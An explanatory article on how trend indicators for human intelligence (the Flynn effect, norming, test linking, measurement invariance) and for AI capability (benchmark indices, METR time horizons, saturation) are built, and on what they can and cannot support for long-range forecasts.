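# Forecasting human and machine intelligence over decades: what trend indicators can and cannot show

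## What is being tracked: test scores of populations and benchmark scores of AI systems

Psychologists have tested the mental abilities of whole populations for about a century. For most of that time, average scores rose from one generation to the next in nearly every country with usable records, a trend called the Flynn effect. For a few years, researchers have also tracked the progress of AI systems, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that many systems attempt. A mean test score or a benchmark result becomes a trend indicator when someone measures it repeatedly to show change over time. Both records show strong trends, which forecasters have extended into the future.

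The effect is named after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. His 1984 paper, *The Mean IQ of Americans*, reports that American IQ scores had been rising for decades, but scores on the SAT, the admission test for American colleges, had fallen. If both tests track how able young Americans are, one of the two trends looks wrong.

IQ and SAT trends can differ without either being wrong. The tests call for different skills, and different people take them: a publisher picks a representative sample to set the scale of an IQ test, while the SAT takers are whoever applies to college that year. The two trends alone don't show which of these differences matters, or whether some other one does. Before reading any trend as a change in ability, a forecaster should ask whether the scale stayed the same, who took the test and under what conditions, what a point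 means for what people can do outside the test, and what caused the change. The cause matters most for forecasting, because the trend will continue only as long as its causes do, or as long as new ones replace them.

### How an intelligence test gets its scale

A raw score on an intelligence test is roughly a count of correct answers, and means very little on its own. To make scores interpretable, the publisher gives the test to a sample that resembles the population, then converts the raw scores so that the sample has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Psychologists call this norming, or standardisation. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. If they follow a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and a little over 2% score below 70.

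The Wechsler scales have been the most popular IQ tests for more than half a century, and the newest one for adults is the WAIS-5. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) describes how the publisher set its norms by testing 2,020 people aged 16 to 90 between February 2023 and January 2024. The sample closely matched American census proportions for sex, ethnicity, education and region.

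Norming hides trends in IQ scores because each new edition of a test resets the average to 100. The average American IQ was about 100 in the 1950s and is about 100 now, regardless of any change in how well Americans do on these tests. That change shows up only when the same people take an old edition and a new one. If they average 103 on the old edition and 100 on the new, the sample used to norm the new edition is 3 points better at this sort of test than the sample used to norm the old one.

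The publisher of the WAIS-5 ran that comparison. A group of 186 people took both the new test and its predecessor, normed in 2007–2008, about four weeks apart. The order varied so that practice would not favour either test. Winter and colleagues had expected a gain of 3 points a decade but calculated 1.2. They found the same gain in a second group, 98 sixteen-year-olds who took the WAIS-5 and the children's test. The equivalent comparison for the previous pair of adult tests had shown a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points a decade. It is reassuring that the two new groups agree, but both are small, and a pandemic occurred between the old norms and the new.

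The exact figure matters in American death penalty cases because a 2002 Supreme Court ruling bars states from executing people with an intellectual disability, and an IQ of around 70 or below is part of the diagnosis. Old norms produce scores that are too high, so the professional guideline is to subtract 0.3 points for every year since the test was normed. If the true rate is now 1.2 points a decade, this subtracts more than twice as much as it should.

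In the children's data behind *To g or Not to g?*, later-born cohorts gained about 3 points a decade on the Wechsler scales. During the same study, the move to re-standardised editions lowered the main scores by roughly 6 to 13 points, depending on the child's age and the scale. Someone who plotted those IQs without noting which edition each child took could mistake the gain for a decline.

### Latent ability and how to estimate it

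Testers infer ability from a set of answers because nobody observes it directly. The ability that a test is supposed to measure is called a latent ability.

A test can measure a narrow ability, such as vocabulary, or a broad one. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor, or *g*, accounts for this tendency statistically. A full-scale IQ, which combines several subtests, is a proxy for *g*, but scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with *g*. *Executive Function Flynn Effects Are Independent of Psychometric g in Aging Populations* (Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig, 2026) compared 128,610 Europeans aged 50 and over who joined a survey in different years between 2005 and 2022. Verbal fluency, measured by how many animals people could name in a minute, rose by 0.48 standard deviations, or about seven points on an IQ scale. Arithmetic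 scores hardly changed. The gains were unrelated to changes in how strongly the tests correlate with one another, and they shrank considerably after the researchers adjusted for age and education.

Item-response theory is the standard method for getting from answers to a latent ability. Its simplest form, which *The Rasch model (1PLM)* sets out, has one number for the person and one for the question:

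P(correct) = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

Here θ is the person's ability and δ is the difficulty of the item, which is psychologists' term for a single question. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between θ and δ, and is 50% when they are equal.

Imagine a test with three items, of difficulty −1, 0 and 1.5. A person whose ability is 0 has a 73% chance of solving the first, 50% for the second and 18% for the third. For a person whose ability is 1, the chances are 88%, 73% and 38%. In real testing, the ability is unknown and has to be estimated from the answers. If someone solves the first two items and misses the third, multiplying the chances of the three results gives a probability of 0.30 for ability 0, 0.40 for ability 1 and 0.32 for ability 2. The best estimate is therefore close to 1, though with only three items it is very rough. Testing agencies do the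 same for thousands of people and many items at once, and estimate the difficulties along with the abilities.

The method has a large practical advantage in that people can be compared without answering the same questions. However, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) makes the general point that item-response models provide no absolute scale, so somebody has to choose the zero and the unit. This matters for trends because a score of 500 in one year means the same as 500 in another only if something ties the two scales together.

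### The human records

Apart from repeated norming, the longest records come from armies. Several European countries have tested nearly all young men at conscription, sometimes with the same questions for decades. Denmark introduced its test in 1957 and has not changed the questions since. The test covers logical, verbal, numerical and spatial problems, none of them multiple-choice, and the top score is 78.

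School surveys are newer and closer to the curriculum. PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, is the OECD's recurring survey of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The 2022 design called for at least 150 schools per country and, in the usual computer version, 42 students from each. PISA's statisticians use a two-parameter version of the formula above, in which the extra parameter describes how sharply an item separates stronger from weaker students. As the OECD explains the scale, a student with a higher score is more likely to answer any given question correctly. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, or NAEP, tests samples of American schoolchildren, and its long-term series go back to the early 1970s. The OECD also tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem solving through PIAAC, the Programme for the International Assessment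 of Adult Competencies.

These surveys measure what people have learned at least as much as how well they reason, so a fall in PISA scores does not necessarily mean a fall in IQ.

### How large the Flynn effect is

The usual estimate of the rise in IQ scores is three points a decade. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, pooled 271 samples with almost 4 million people from 31 countries, and found an average gain of 0.28 points a year on full-scale IQ between 1909 and 2013. The gain was largest, at 0.41 points a year, on tests of fluid intelligence, where people reason about unfamiliar problems. It was 0.30 on spatial tests and 0.21 on tests of crystallised intelligence, which draw on knowledge such as vocabulary. Adults gained more than children, and the gains had shrunk in recent decades.

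A gain of 0.28 points a year adds up to 28 points in a century. Taken literally, that gain means the average person of the 1910s would score about 72 on the norms of the 2010s, near the cutoff for intellectual disability. That is hard to believe of a whole population, which is one reason to doubt that the points measure a single unchanging ability.

Trends in IQ scores have been mixed since about 1995. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* lists slower gains in the United States, no change in Australia, and losses in Norway, Austria and also the United States, where results evidently vary by study. Andrzejewski and colleagues add that one American study found losses in most abilities but a clear gain in mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes.

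Denmark has the best record of a rise in test scores that slowed and then reversed. Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues (2021), in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, used records on 1,556,770 men born between 1940 and 2000. They set the mean for men born in 1940 at 100 and estimated a mean of 108.9 for those born in 1980, who faced the draft board in the late 1990s. The estimated gain was 3.8 points across the birth years of the 1940s, then 2.5, 1.3 and 0.3 over the next three decades. Scores then fell by an estimated 0.6 points across the birth years of the 1980s and 1.3 across those of the 1990s.

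The peak is less certain than a figure like 108.9 suggests. Complete scores exist only for men born up to 1958 and from 1987 on, and Hegelund and colleagues filled the gap with a fitted curve. A full point of the last decade's decline occurred between two consecutive birth years, just when the army moved the test from paper to computer. The long slowdown looks solid to the extent that the curve is accurate for the middle years, but the size of the decline is much less certain.

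*Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, from the University of Vienna, is the widest recent synthesis. It combines more than 3,000 score changes between 1909 and 2025, covering over 2 million people, and sorts the tests into more than 30 kinds of ability, where earlier work had mostly used three or four. Yearly changes ranged from −0.11 to +0.30 IQ points depending on the ability. If these rates held for fifty years, scores would fall by five or six points for the ability with the steepest decline and rise by fifteen for the one with the fastest growth. A forecast of "intelligence" therefore depends heavily on which ability the forecaster means.

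Comparing scores across years requires measurement invariance, which means that people of equal latent ability must get equal expected scores whatever the year of testing. The Vienna group found that this condition often fails, badly enough to limit what anyone can conclude from the trends, including those for single abilities. The range from −0.11 to +0.30 is therefore best taken as a description of scores.

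### The AI records

An AI benchmark works much like an exam, with fixed problems, a marking rule and a score, usually the percentage solved. WinoGrande consists of short common-sense puzzles about what a word in a sentence refers to. FrontierMath contains hard mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified requires repairs to real software. Benchmarks are limited as trend indicators because they reach a ceiling, the point at which strong systems solve nearly everything and the test can no longer tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks reach it within years or even months. Publishers of IQ tests, by comparison, can usually wait ten to fifteen years before they need a new edition.

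A combined index is an attempt to get a longer line out of short ones. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks and fitted them to this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before, exp(x) / (1 + exp(x)). This is in effect the two-parameter item-response model, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. The scale is as arbitrary as a human one, so Ho and colleagues fixed it by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 2.65 in its high setting.

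The formula gives those two models predicted scores of about 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, and 26% and 50% on a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 2.65. The difference in capability is the same, but the gap in scores is less than half as large on WinoGrande, the easier benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, continuously updated version of this measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

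Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier, meaning the models that were the best available on the day of their release, rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The Danish record instead follows the average man of each birth year. A fair human parallel to the AI record would be the score of the best test-taker in each cohort, but the Flynn effect is usually quoted as a change in average scores.

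The index also assumes that one number can represent everything a model can do, which Ho and colleagues call false but adopt for simplicity. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula implied on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark with images, while roughly the reverse was true of Google's Gemini models.

The time horizon uses a more natural unit, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. At that probability, a system with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The best-known series comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely matched the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). By their conversion,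 a year's gain in the frontier score corresponds to a time horizon that doubles every four to five months. The two measures therefore agree, at least for the kinds of task that their makers chose to include.

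## Keeping one scale while the tests change

The Danish army has kept the same test questions since 1957, but hardly anyone else who tracks ability over decades has managed to do so. Most long series join results from several tests, so the reliability of a trend depends on how well those tests are linked.

### Why tests do not last

Repeating the same questions doesn't guarantee measurement invariance, because a question can become easier or harder as the world changes. NAEP's science survey included an item on acid rain in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988, and it became easier for American pupils. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, passes on the likely explanation that acid rain was often in the news. Pupils had probably not become better at science in general. Other items become harder as their content dates.

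Questions also leak. Mazzeo and von Davier's 2008 report for the OECD, *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, describes the ideal as giving the same comprehensive pool of questions repeatedly. Agencies can't do that, because they have to publish some questions and worry about keeping the others secret. Scores can also get so close to a test's maximum that it can no longer show improvement.

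An agency that changes its test questions weakens the comparison with earlier years, but if it keeps them, it ends up measuring what pupils used to learn. Andrew Ho (2022) calls this an apparent paradox in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*. The usual remedy is linking, which puts scores from different tests on one scale using items or test-takers the tests share.

### How linking works

Publishers of IQ tests link editions through a norm comparison, in which the same people take both editions. Suppose a publisher norms one edition in 2000 and the next in 2020, and a group averages 106 on the old norms and 100 on the new. The 2020 norming sample therefore performed 6 points better than the 2000 sample, a gain of 3 points a decade.

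Suppose the link is off by 2 points, perhaps because one of the norming samples was slightly more able than the population. The true difference could then be anywhere from 4 to 8 points, and the rate from 2 to 4 points a decade. A forecaster who extends the trend for fifty years would predict a gain of 10 to 20 points. If the two editions were only ten years apart, the same 2-point error would widen the range to between 1 and 5 points a decade. Testing a larger group on both editions wouldn't help, because the error is in the norms.

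A century of data needs several such links. If each of four links has a typical error of 2 points and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total has a typical error of 4 points, or half a point a decade over eighty years. But if every new norming sample is 2 points too able relative to the one before, the errors add up to 8 points, and the estimated rate is wrong by one point a decade, however long the series gets.

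Anchor items can link two tests even if nobody has taken both in full. A testing agency keeps some old questions, the anchors, in the new test and estimates the difficulty of all items separately in each year. Each year's scale starts with its own zero, for example the average ability of that year's test-takers. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the first year and −1.3, −0.3 and 0.7 in the second, so that all three look 0.3 easier. If the anchors themselves haven't become easier, the test-takers' average ability must have risen by 0.3, so the agency adds 0.3 to every ability and difficulty from the second year. This also puts the new questions, which nobody answered in the first year, on the first year's scale.

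One bad anchor can distort the estimate. If the third item had appeared in the news and come out at 0.1 instead of 0.7, the average shift would be 0.5, and the gain would look two-thirds larger than it was. With thirty anchors, the same item would add only 0.02 to the estimate.

The number of anchors varies a lot. PISA's mathematics tests of 2000 and 2003 shared just 20 items, and the OECD reported trends for only two parts of the subject. PISA's reading trend through 2006 depended on 28 of the 141 items from 2000. NAEP kept ten of its thirteen blocks of grade 8 reading questions from 2005 to 2007. Mazzeo and von Davier knew of no convincing research on how many anchors are enough, though they advised PISA to use more. They also suggest a sensible standard, that different sets of suitable anchors should give roughly the same trend.

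The most direct way to link two tests is to give both at the same time, either to the same people, as in a norm comparison, or one to each of two random groups, which avoids practice effects. Testing agencies call this a bridge study. It can also show whether the new test shifts all scores by a constant or widens the gap between weak and strong performers, which a comparison of two averages can't.

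Andrew Ho ranks bridge studies, which link an old test to a new one, as bronze, silver or gold. In a bronze study, the agency puts a few old items into the new test. In a silver study, it gives both tests in the second year. In a gold study, it gives both tests in both years, so researchers can check whether the gap between them is changing. Silver and gold studies cost more, but if the link fails, researchers can still use the old test to measure the change between the two years.

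### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP learned the value of bridge studies from its 1986 reading survey. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that 9- and 17-year-olds did much worse than in the previous survey, in 1984, while 13-year-olds did slightly better. The falls were far larger than any earlier change since the programme's first reading results in 1971.

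NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, did not believe the drop in reading scores was real, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988). He argued that a real collapse of that size would have been obvious to everyone, and that neither test publishers nor state officials had seen anything like it. Scores in the other subjects also looked normal. NAEP's staff looked into sampling, statistical procedures and even the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a testing day, but found no explanation.

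Most members of a panel appointed by the Education Department blamed the apparent decline on changes in the test and in how schools gave it. Rothman (1988) reports in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that they found testing had started 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984, and pupils had to answer more background questions. The panel also suspected that the 1984 average had been unusually high. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics. The panel's chairman replied that curricula don't change that fast.

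The booklets had also changed, as Mazzeo and von Davier describe. The 1986 test repeated passages and questions from 1984, but in different groupings and positions. Reading appeared next to writing in the 1984 booklets, and next to mathematics and science in 1986. Each block of questions was one or two minutes longer and contained more questions. The ink colour and line length were different, and pupils now filled in an oval instead of circling their answer.

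NAEP could not measure how much the changes mattered until 1988, when it drew two equivalent random samples at each age and tested one with the 1984 booklets and procedures and the other with the 1986 ones. The average scores differed by 2 to 8 points, or 0.05 to 0.22 standard deviations, depending on age. At ages 13 and 17, the differences of 0.16 and 0.22 standard deviations were larger than any change in reading that NAEP had reported between 1971 and 1984.

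Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. They concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages and was back at its 1984 level in 1988, as Rothman (1990) reported in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. On their account, the new format explains most of the apparent drop and a small real decline explains the rest. The recovery also counts against Chall's explanation, since a change in teaching is unlikely to have reversed within two years.

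Putting an exact percentage on the share explained would be a mistake. Zwick and colleagues wrote that the results "are not fully understood", and NAEP again declined to report the 1986 scores. The pattern by age is also odd. The format made the least difference for 9-year-olds, whose scores had fallen steeply, and a substantial difference for 13-year-olds, whose scores had seemed to rise. Because the experiment tested all the changes together, nobody knows whether the ink mattered or only the order of the questions.

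The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) followed the advice "When measuring change, do not change the measure" by splitting into two surveys. Kolen explains that the long-term trend survey kept its booklets and procedures, while the main survey could change with the curriculum. Their results have sometimes differed. For example, the main survey showed larger gains in high-school writing.

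Andrew Ho prefers gradual replacement. He compares a test series with the consumer price index, in which statisticians eventually swap the rotary phone for a mobile phone and still get a useful rate of inflation. He wants scores to be comparable within any window of four to eight years, but does not insist on strict comparability with the first year. This seems right for judging whether schools have improved recently. It is less helpful for comparing the 1970s with the 2020s, because that requires scores to stay comparable through every change in between.

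### What the WAIS-5 comparison found

The WAIS-5 comparison is a single link of this kind. The 186 people who took both editions averaged 101.6 on the old norms and 99.7 on the new. That difference of 1.9 points over nearly sixteen years puts the Flynn effect among American adults at 1.2 points a decade instead of the expected 3.

Chance alone probably can't explain the low figure. The two sets of IQs correlated at 0.92, so most people scored similarly on both tests. By a rough calculation, the difference has a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. Allowing for chance in the two norming samples, each of more than 2,000 people, raises the margin to about 1.3 points. A rate of 3 points a decade would have required a difference of 4.7 points.

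The group of 98 sixteen-year-olds adds less evidence than it seems to. They averaged 100.4 on the children's test and 99.2 on the WAIS-5, a difference of 1.2 points. By the same rough calculation, the margin of error is nearly 2 points, which only just excludes the old rate. Both groups showed a difference of exactly 1.2 partly by luck. Both comparisons also use the same new norms, so an unrepresentative WAIS-5 sample would have distorted both in the same direction.

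The bigger worry is that the test changed. Winter and colleagues point out that the full-scale IQ combined ten subtests in the old edition and combines seven in the new one. The share of the score from working memory and processing speed fell from 40% to under 29%. The publisher also dropped the arithmetic subtest, added a new memory task and substantially revised another. Because gains differ by subtest, changing the mix can change the measured Flynn effect even if people haven't changed. Winter and colleagues accept this as a rival explanation for at least part of the slowdown. Researchers could test it by computing the gain from only the subtests that both editions share, which I expect are the best anchors available.

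The size of the correction for old norms can decide a legal case. Winter and colleagues describe a death-row prisoner, under the pseudonym Jerome D., who scored 80 on the old edition in 2024. His state accepted a diagnosis of intellectual disability only if the adjusted IQ was 75 or below. At 3 points a decade, the correction is 5 points and his adjusted IQ is 75, which is within the limit. At 1.2 points a decade, the correction is 2 points and his adjusted IQ is 78, which is too high.

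### Ceilings and a corrected benchmark

An AI benchmark can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in little more than a year. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, by the Chinese outlet QbitAI (September 2026), reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores had reached the ceiling.

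Progress barely raises scores that are already near a test's maximum. Under the formula behind Epoch's index, a year's gain at the frontier (0.55 units) lifts a system from 50% to 63% on a test of 43 problems with a slope of 1, which is almost six more problems. The same gain lifts a system that starts at 97.6% to 98.6%, which is less than half a problem, so a chart of the scores would show a plateau.

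The problems had also changed between the two dates. The launch version had 50, and the corrected version that Epoch published in June 2026 had 43. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version, which was part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answers in a test's key lower the highest score a system can get, and some coding benchmarks have this problem too.

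Removing problems in the correction can't by itself explain the rise from 5% to 97.6%. A score of 5% on the old set means two or three problems solved, and even three out of 43 would be only 7%. But errors in the answer keys could have caused some correct solutions to be marked wrong in 2025, so the true starting point is uncertain. Running the 2025 models on the corrected problems would settle this. Unlike a person, an old model can be tested on new problems years later without having aged or practised, as long as it is still available.

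### How Epoch joins benchmarks into one scale

Epoch's "Rosetta Stone" method relies on models that have been tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose a model scores 88% on an easy benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1. The formula gives it a capability of about 2. If it also scores 27% on a harder benchmark with the same slope, that benchmark's difficulty must be about 3. A newer model that scores 73% on the harder benchmark then has a capability of about 4, even if it was never tested on the easy one.

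Ho and colleagues do this for all models and benchmarks at once, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They leave out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks on one scale. The fit is good for benchmarks with more than 40 scores (an average R² of 0.81).

The method simplifies by giving each model a single number and by assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. In practice, random guessing gives 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and errors in the answer key can keep the top score below 100%. Many of the results also come from outside sources that ran different models through different harnesses, so part of what looks like capability may be better tooling.

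The scale is least reliable for new benchmarks, because it is hard to estimate a test's difficulty when almost every model fails it. Ho and colleagues warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks. Tier 4 was one of these, and models' scores reached its ceiling within fourteen months of its launch. This fits their warning, but unusually fast progress in mathematics would have had the same effect.

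Because the unit is arbitrary, doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would leave every predicted score unchanged, but the frontier would then rise by 1.1 units a year instead of 0.55. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a different unit. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*, Epoch gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, GPT-5 a score of 150 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 1.05 units apart on the original scale and are about 24 points apart on the index, so one original unit equals roughly 23 points.

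Adding data can also change existing scores. OpenAI's o1 model scores 142.3 in one edition of the index and 142.7 in a later one, although the model itself did not change. The difference is tiny, but a forecaster should still take all values from the same edition.

The choice of curve matters more than the choice of unit. Ho and colleagues used an S-shaped curve to relate capability to benchmark scores and found that capability rose in a straight line over time, which makes extrapolation tempting. With a different curve, the same scores could produce a line that bends. Whether progress looks steady therefore depends partly on the scale, and the scores alone can't show that one unit at the top represents as much ability as one unit at the bottom.

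### Costa's audit of the AI record

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones and became an audit of the data. The single-author preprint uses evidence up to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 selected systems, 27 closed and 35 with openly available weights. Costa says these are a sample, not a census.

Many forecasts tie future capability to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Checking that connection requires systems with known values for both. Costa found estimates of training compute for 43 of the 62 systems and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven systems had both. The gaps are not random, because all the systems with a time horizon were closed, and compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. A forecaster who treats the missing figures as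 random is making an assumption about which companies disclose them.

The record also depends heavily on one source. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 (73%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. These results share tasks and methods, so an error in the programme could affect all of them, and they can't count as 52 independent confirmations. The share is this high partly because Costa built the sample to compare compute with time horizons. Ho and colleagues, who had a different aim, drew on a much wider range of benchmarks.

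Costa's most important result concerns METR's change of task suite from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1. Seven systems had results on both suites. Costa plotted their new time horizons against the old on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a doubling, and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplies every system's time horizon by the same factor, leaving the growth rate unchanged. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390.

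Taken at face value, a slope of 1.206 means one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If time horizons doubled every six months on the old suite, they would double every five months on the new one for the same systems. The gap grows with the length of the forecast. Over five years, time horizons would increase roughly 1,000-fold on the old suite and 4,300-fold on the new one.

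Seven systems is a very small sample. Leaving out one system at a time moved the slope between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single system produced the result, but the confidence interval only just excludes 1. Small studies that barely reach significance tend to overstate the effect. On the other hand, Costa's simple method ignores the uncertainty in the old time horizons, which usually makes a slope look too flat. It is reasonable to believe that the new suite stretches the scale, but correcting a forecast by exactly 1.206 is much harder to justify.

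A second comparison shows how much the answer can depend on the scale. Costa took six systems with scores on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating MMLU-Pro scores to MMLU scores was 0.976 with the S-shaped transformation that Epoch uses, 1.312 with plain percentages and 1.984 with their logarithms. The gaps between systems on MMLU-Pro therefore range from about the same as on MMLU to nearly twice as large, depending on the scale the analyst chooses. The two tests also differ in content, and Costa does not claim that they measure the same thing.

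Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. With six or seven systems, Costa's comparisons had the customary 80% power only if the slope differed from 1 by at least about 25%. At the slopes Costa observed, the power was 63% for METR's suites and 6% for the MMLU pair, so the MMLU pair's slope of 0.976 is hardly evidence that the true slope is close to 1. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference from 1 would take about 31 common systems for METR's suites and 23 for the MMLU pair. Costa's record has only 26 systems with a METR time horizon. Fewer common systems could be enough if evaluators deliberately chose them from across the whole range of ability.

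In March 2026, METR also revised its results without changing the tasks. The correction, described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, cut the values of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so the correction sets the series back by about a month at most. A one-off error of that size hardly matters to a forecast over several years. A 20% error in the slope matters more because it compounds with every doubling.

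## Whether the same score means the same ability in different years

Any link between two tests relies on something that has stayed the same, such as an anchor item that is exactly as hard for a person of a given ability as it was twenty years earlier. The general form of this condition is called measurement invariance.

A test is invariant over time if, at each level of latent ability, the distribution of scores does not depend on the year:

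P(score | ability, year) = P(score | ability)

If the test is invariant, people whose ability was exactly 0 in 1980 and people whose ability was exactly 0 in 2020 have the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same average score. The number of people with that ability may differ between the years. If the average score of the whole population rises on such a test, ability must have risen.

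Linking tests requires assuming that whatever they share is invariant. Reliability is the consistency with which a test ranks people at one time, and a test can be highly reliable in two different years without being invariant between them. Fuchs (2025), in *Measurement-invariant IQ trajectories*, a master's thesis from Vienna, repeats an analogy by the psychologist Arthur Jensen. The lengths of people's shadows rank them correctly by height if everyone is measured at the same moment. But someone who compared noon shadows in June with those in December would wrongly conclude that people had grown.

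### The levels of invariance

Researchers usually check invariance with a factor model, in which a person's score on subtest j is

score_j = τ_j + λ_j × ability + error_j

The loading, λ_j, is the number of points the score rises for each unit of ability. The intercept, τ_j, is the expected score when ability is zero. The error covers everything else, and its variance is the residual variance. In multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, researchers fit the model to all cohorts at once, force more and more of these numbers to be equal across years, and see how much worse the model fits.

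The loosest level, configural invariance, requires only that the same subtests belong to the same factors in each year. It shows that the test has kept its broad structure, but it doesn't allow researchers to compare amounts of ability. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, which means that a one-unit difference in ability corresponds to the same difference in points in both years. Researchers can then compare how much ability varies, or how closely it is related to schooling. They still can't compare averages, because a subtest might have become easier for everybody.

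Under scalar invariance, which requires equal intercepts across cohorts, people of equal ability have equal expected scores on every subtest, whichever cohort they belong to. A difference between two cohorts' average scores can then count as a difference in ability. Strict invariance also requires equal residual variances, so differences in the spread of scores also come from ability alone. Equal intercepts matter most for interpreting a trend in average scores.

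### How a mean can rise without any change in ability

Suppose a vocabulary test has two items, each with a difficulty of 0, and everyone who takes it has an ability of 0. By the Rasch formula, half the test-takers solve each item, so the average score is 1 out of 2. Twenty years later, a popular film has made the second word familiar, and that item's difficulty has dropped to −1. Test-takers still have an ability of 0, so half still solve the first item, but 73% now solve the second, and the average score is 1.23. A tester who assumed that neither item had changed would wrongly conclude from the new average that ability had risen to 0.47.

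The separate results for the two items suggest that an item changed, because a real gain of 0.47 would have brought both to about 62%. But the tester can't tell from these results which item it was. If ability had risen to 1 and the first word had become harder by one unit, the percentages would also be 50% and 73%. A longer test helps, because the tester can see whether most of the items moved together.

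However, if both words had become familiar to the same degree, 73% of people would solve each one, just as if ability had risen by one unit. Tests of invariance can detect items that move differently from the rest, but not a change that makes all the items easier or harder by the same amount.

Fuchs repeats a real example from the psychologist Jelte Wicherts, in which more people could define "terminate" after *The Terminator* came out and fewer could define "Kremlin" after *Gremlins*.

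### Where the gains were in the Dutch and Norwegian records

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, tested for invariance across cohorts in five data sets. Three were Dutch: adult Wechsler scores from 1967 to 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 to 1995 and a children's test from 1982 to 1993. The other two were reanalyses of published results from Estonia and Denmark. Invariance did not hold. Some subtests showed uniform bias, meaning that people of equal ability scored differently depending on their cohort, by the same amount at every level of ability. In the factor model, this is a shift in the intercept.

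These results are evidence against the simplest reading of the Flynn effect, in which a rise in a few broad abilities lifts every subtest in proportion to its loading. They do not show how much ability rose, and a real rise could explain the gains on subtests that showed no bias. Beaujean (2014) argues more generally that a difference in average scores is only "prima facie evidence" about the Flynn effect until someone has examined the test.

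Norway's scores can be compared without linking different versions of a test, because the army has given young men the same test every year since 1954. The test covers figure matrices (completing a pattern of shapes), word similarities and mathematical reasoning. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that scores generally rose until 1993, mainly because of the matrices, and that the later decline came mainly from the word and number tests. A chart of total scores therefore shows one curve rising and falling, even though different skills account for the rise and the decline.

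Nordmo and colleagues used multi-group factor analysis together with a model called MIMIC (multiple indicators, multiple causes). In simplified form, it gives the year two ways to affect a subtest:

score_j = λ_j × ability + α_j × year + error_j

General ability can change from year to year, which shifts expected scores on every subtest in proportion to its loading. The year can also affect a subtest directly, through α_j. If α_j is not zero, people of equal general ability have different expected scores on that subtest in different years. Nordmo and colleagues concluded that changes in the general factor explain neither the gains nor the losses. They advise against using the scores in long-term research without allowing for changes in how the test works. Their advice is also relevant to a well-known comparison of Norwegian brothers based on army scores.

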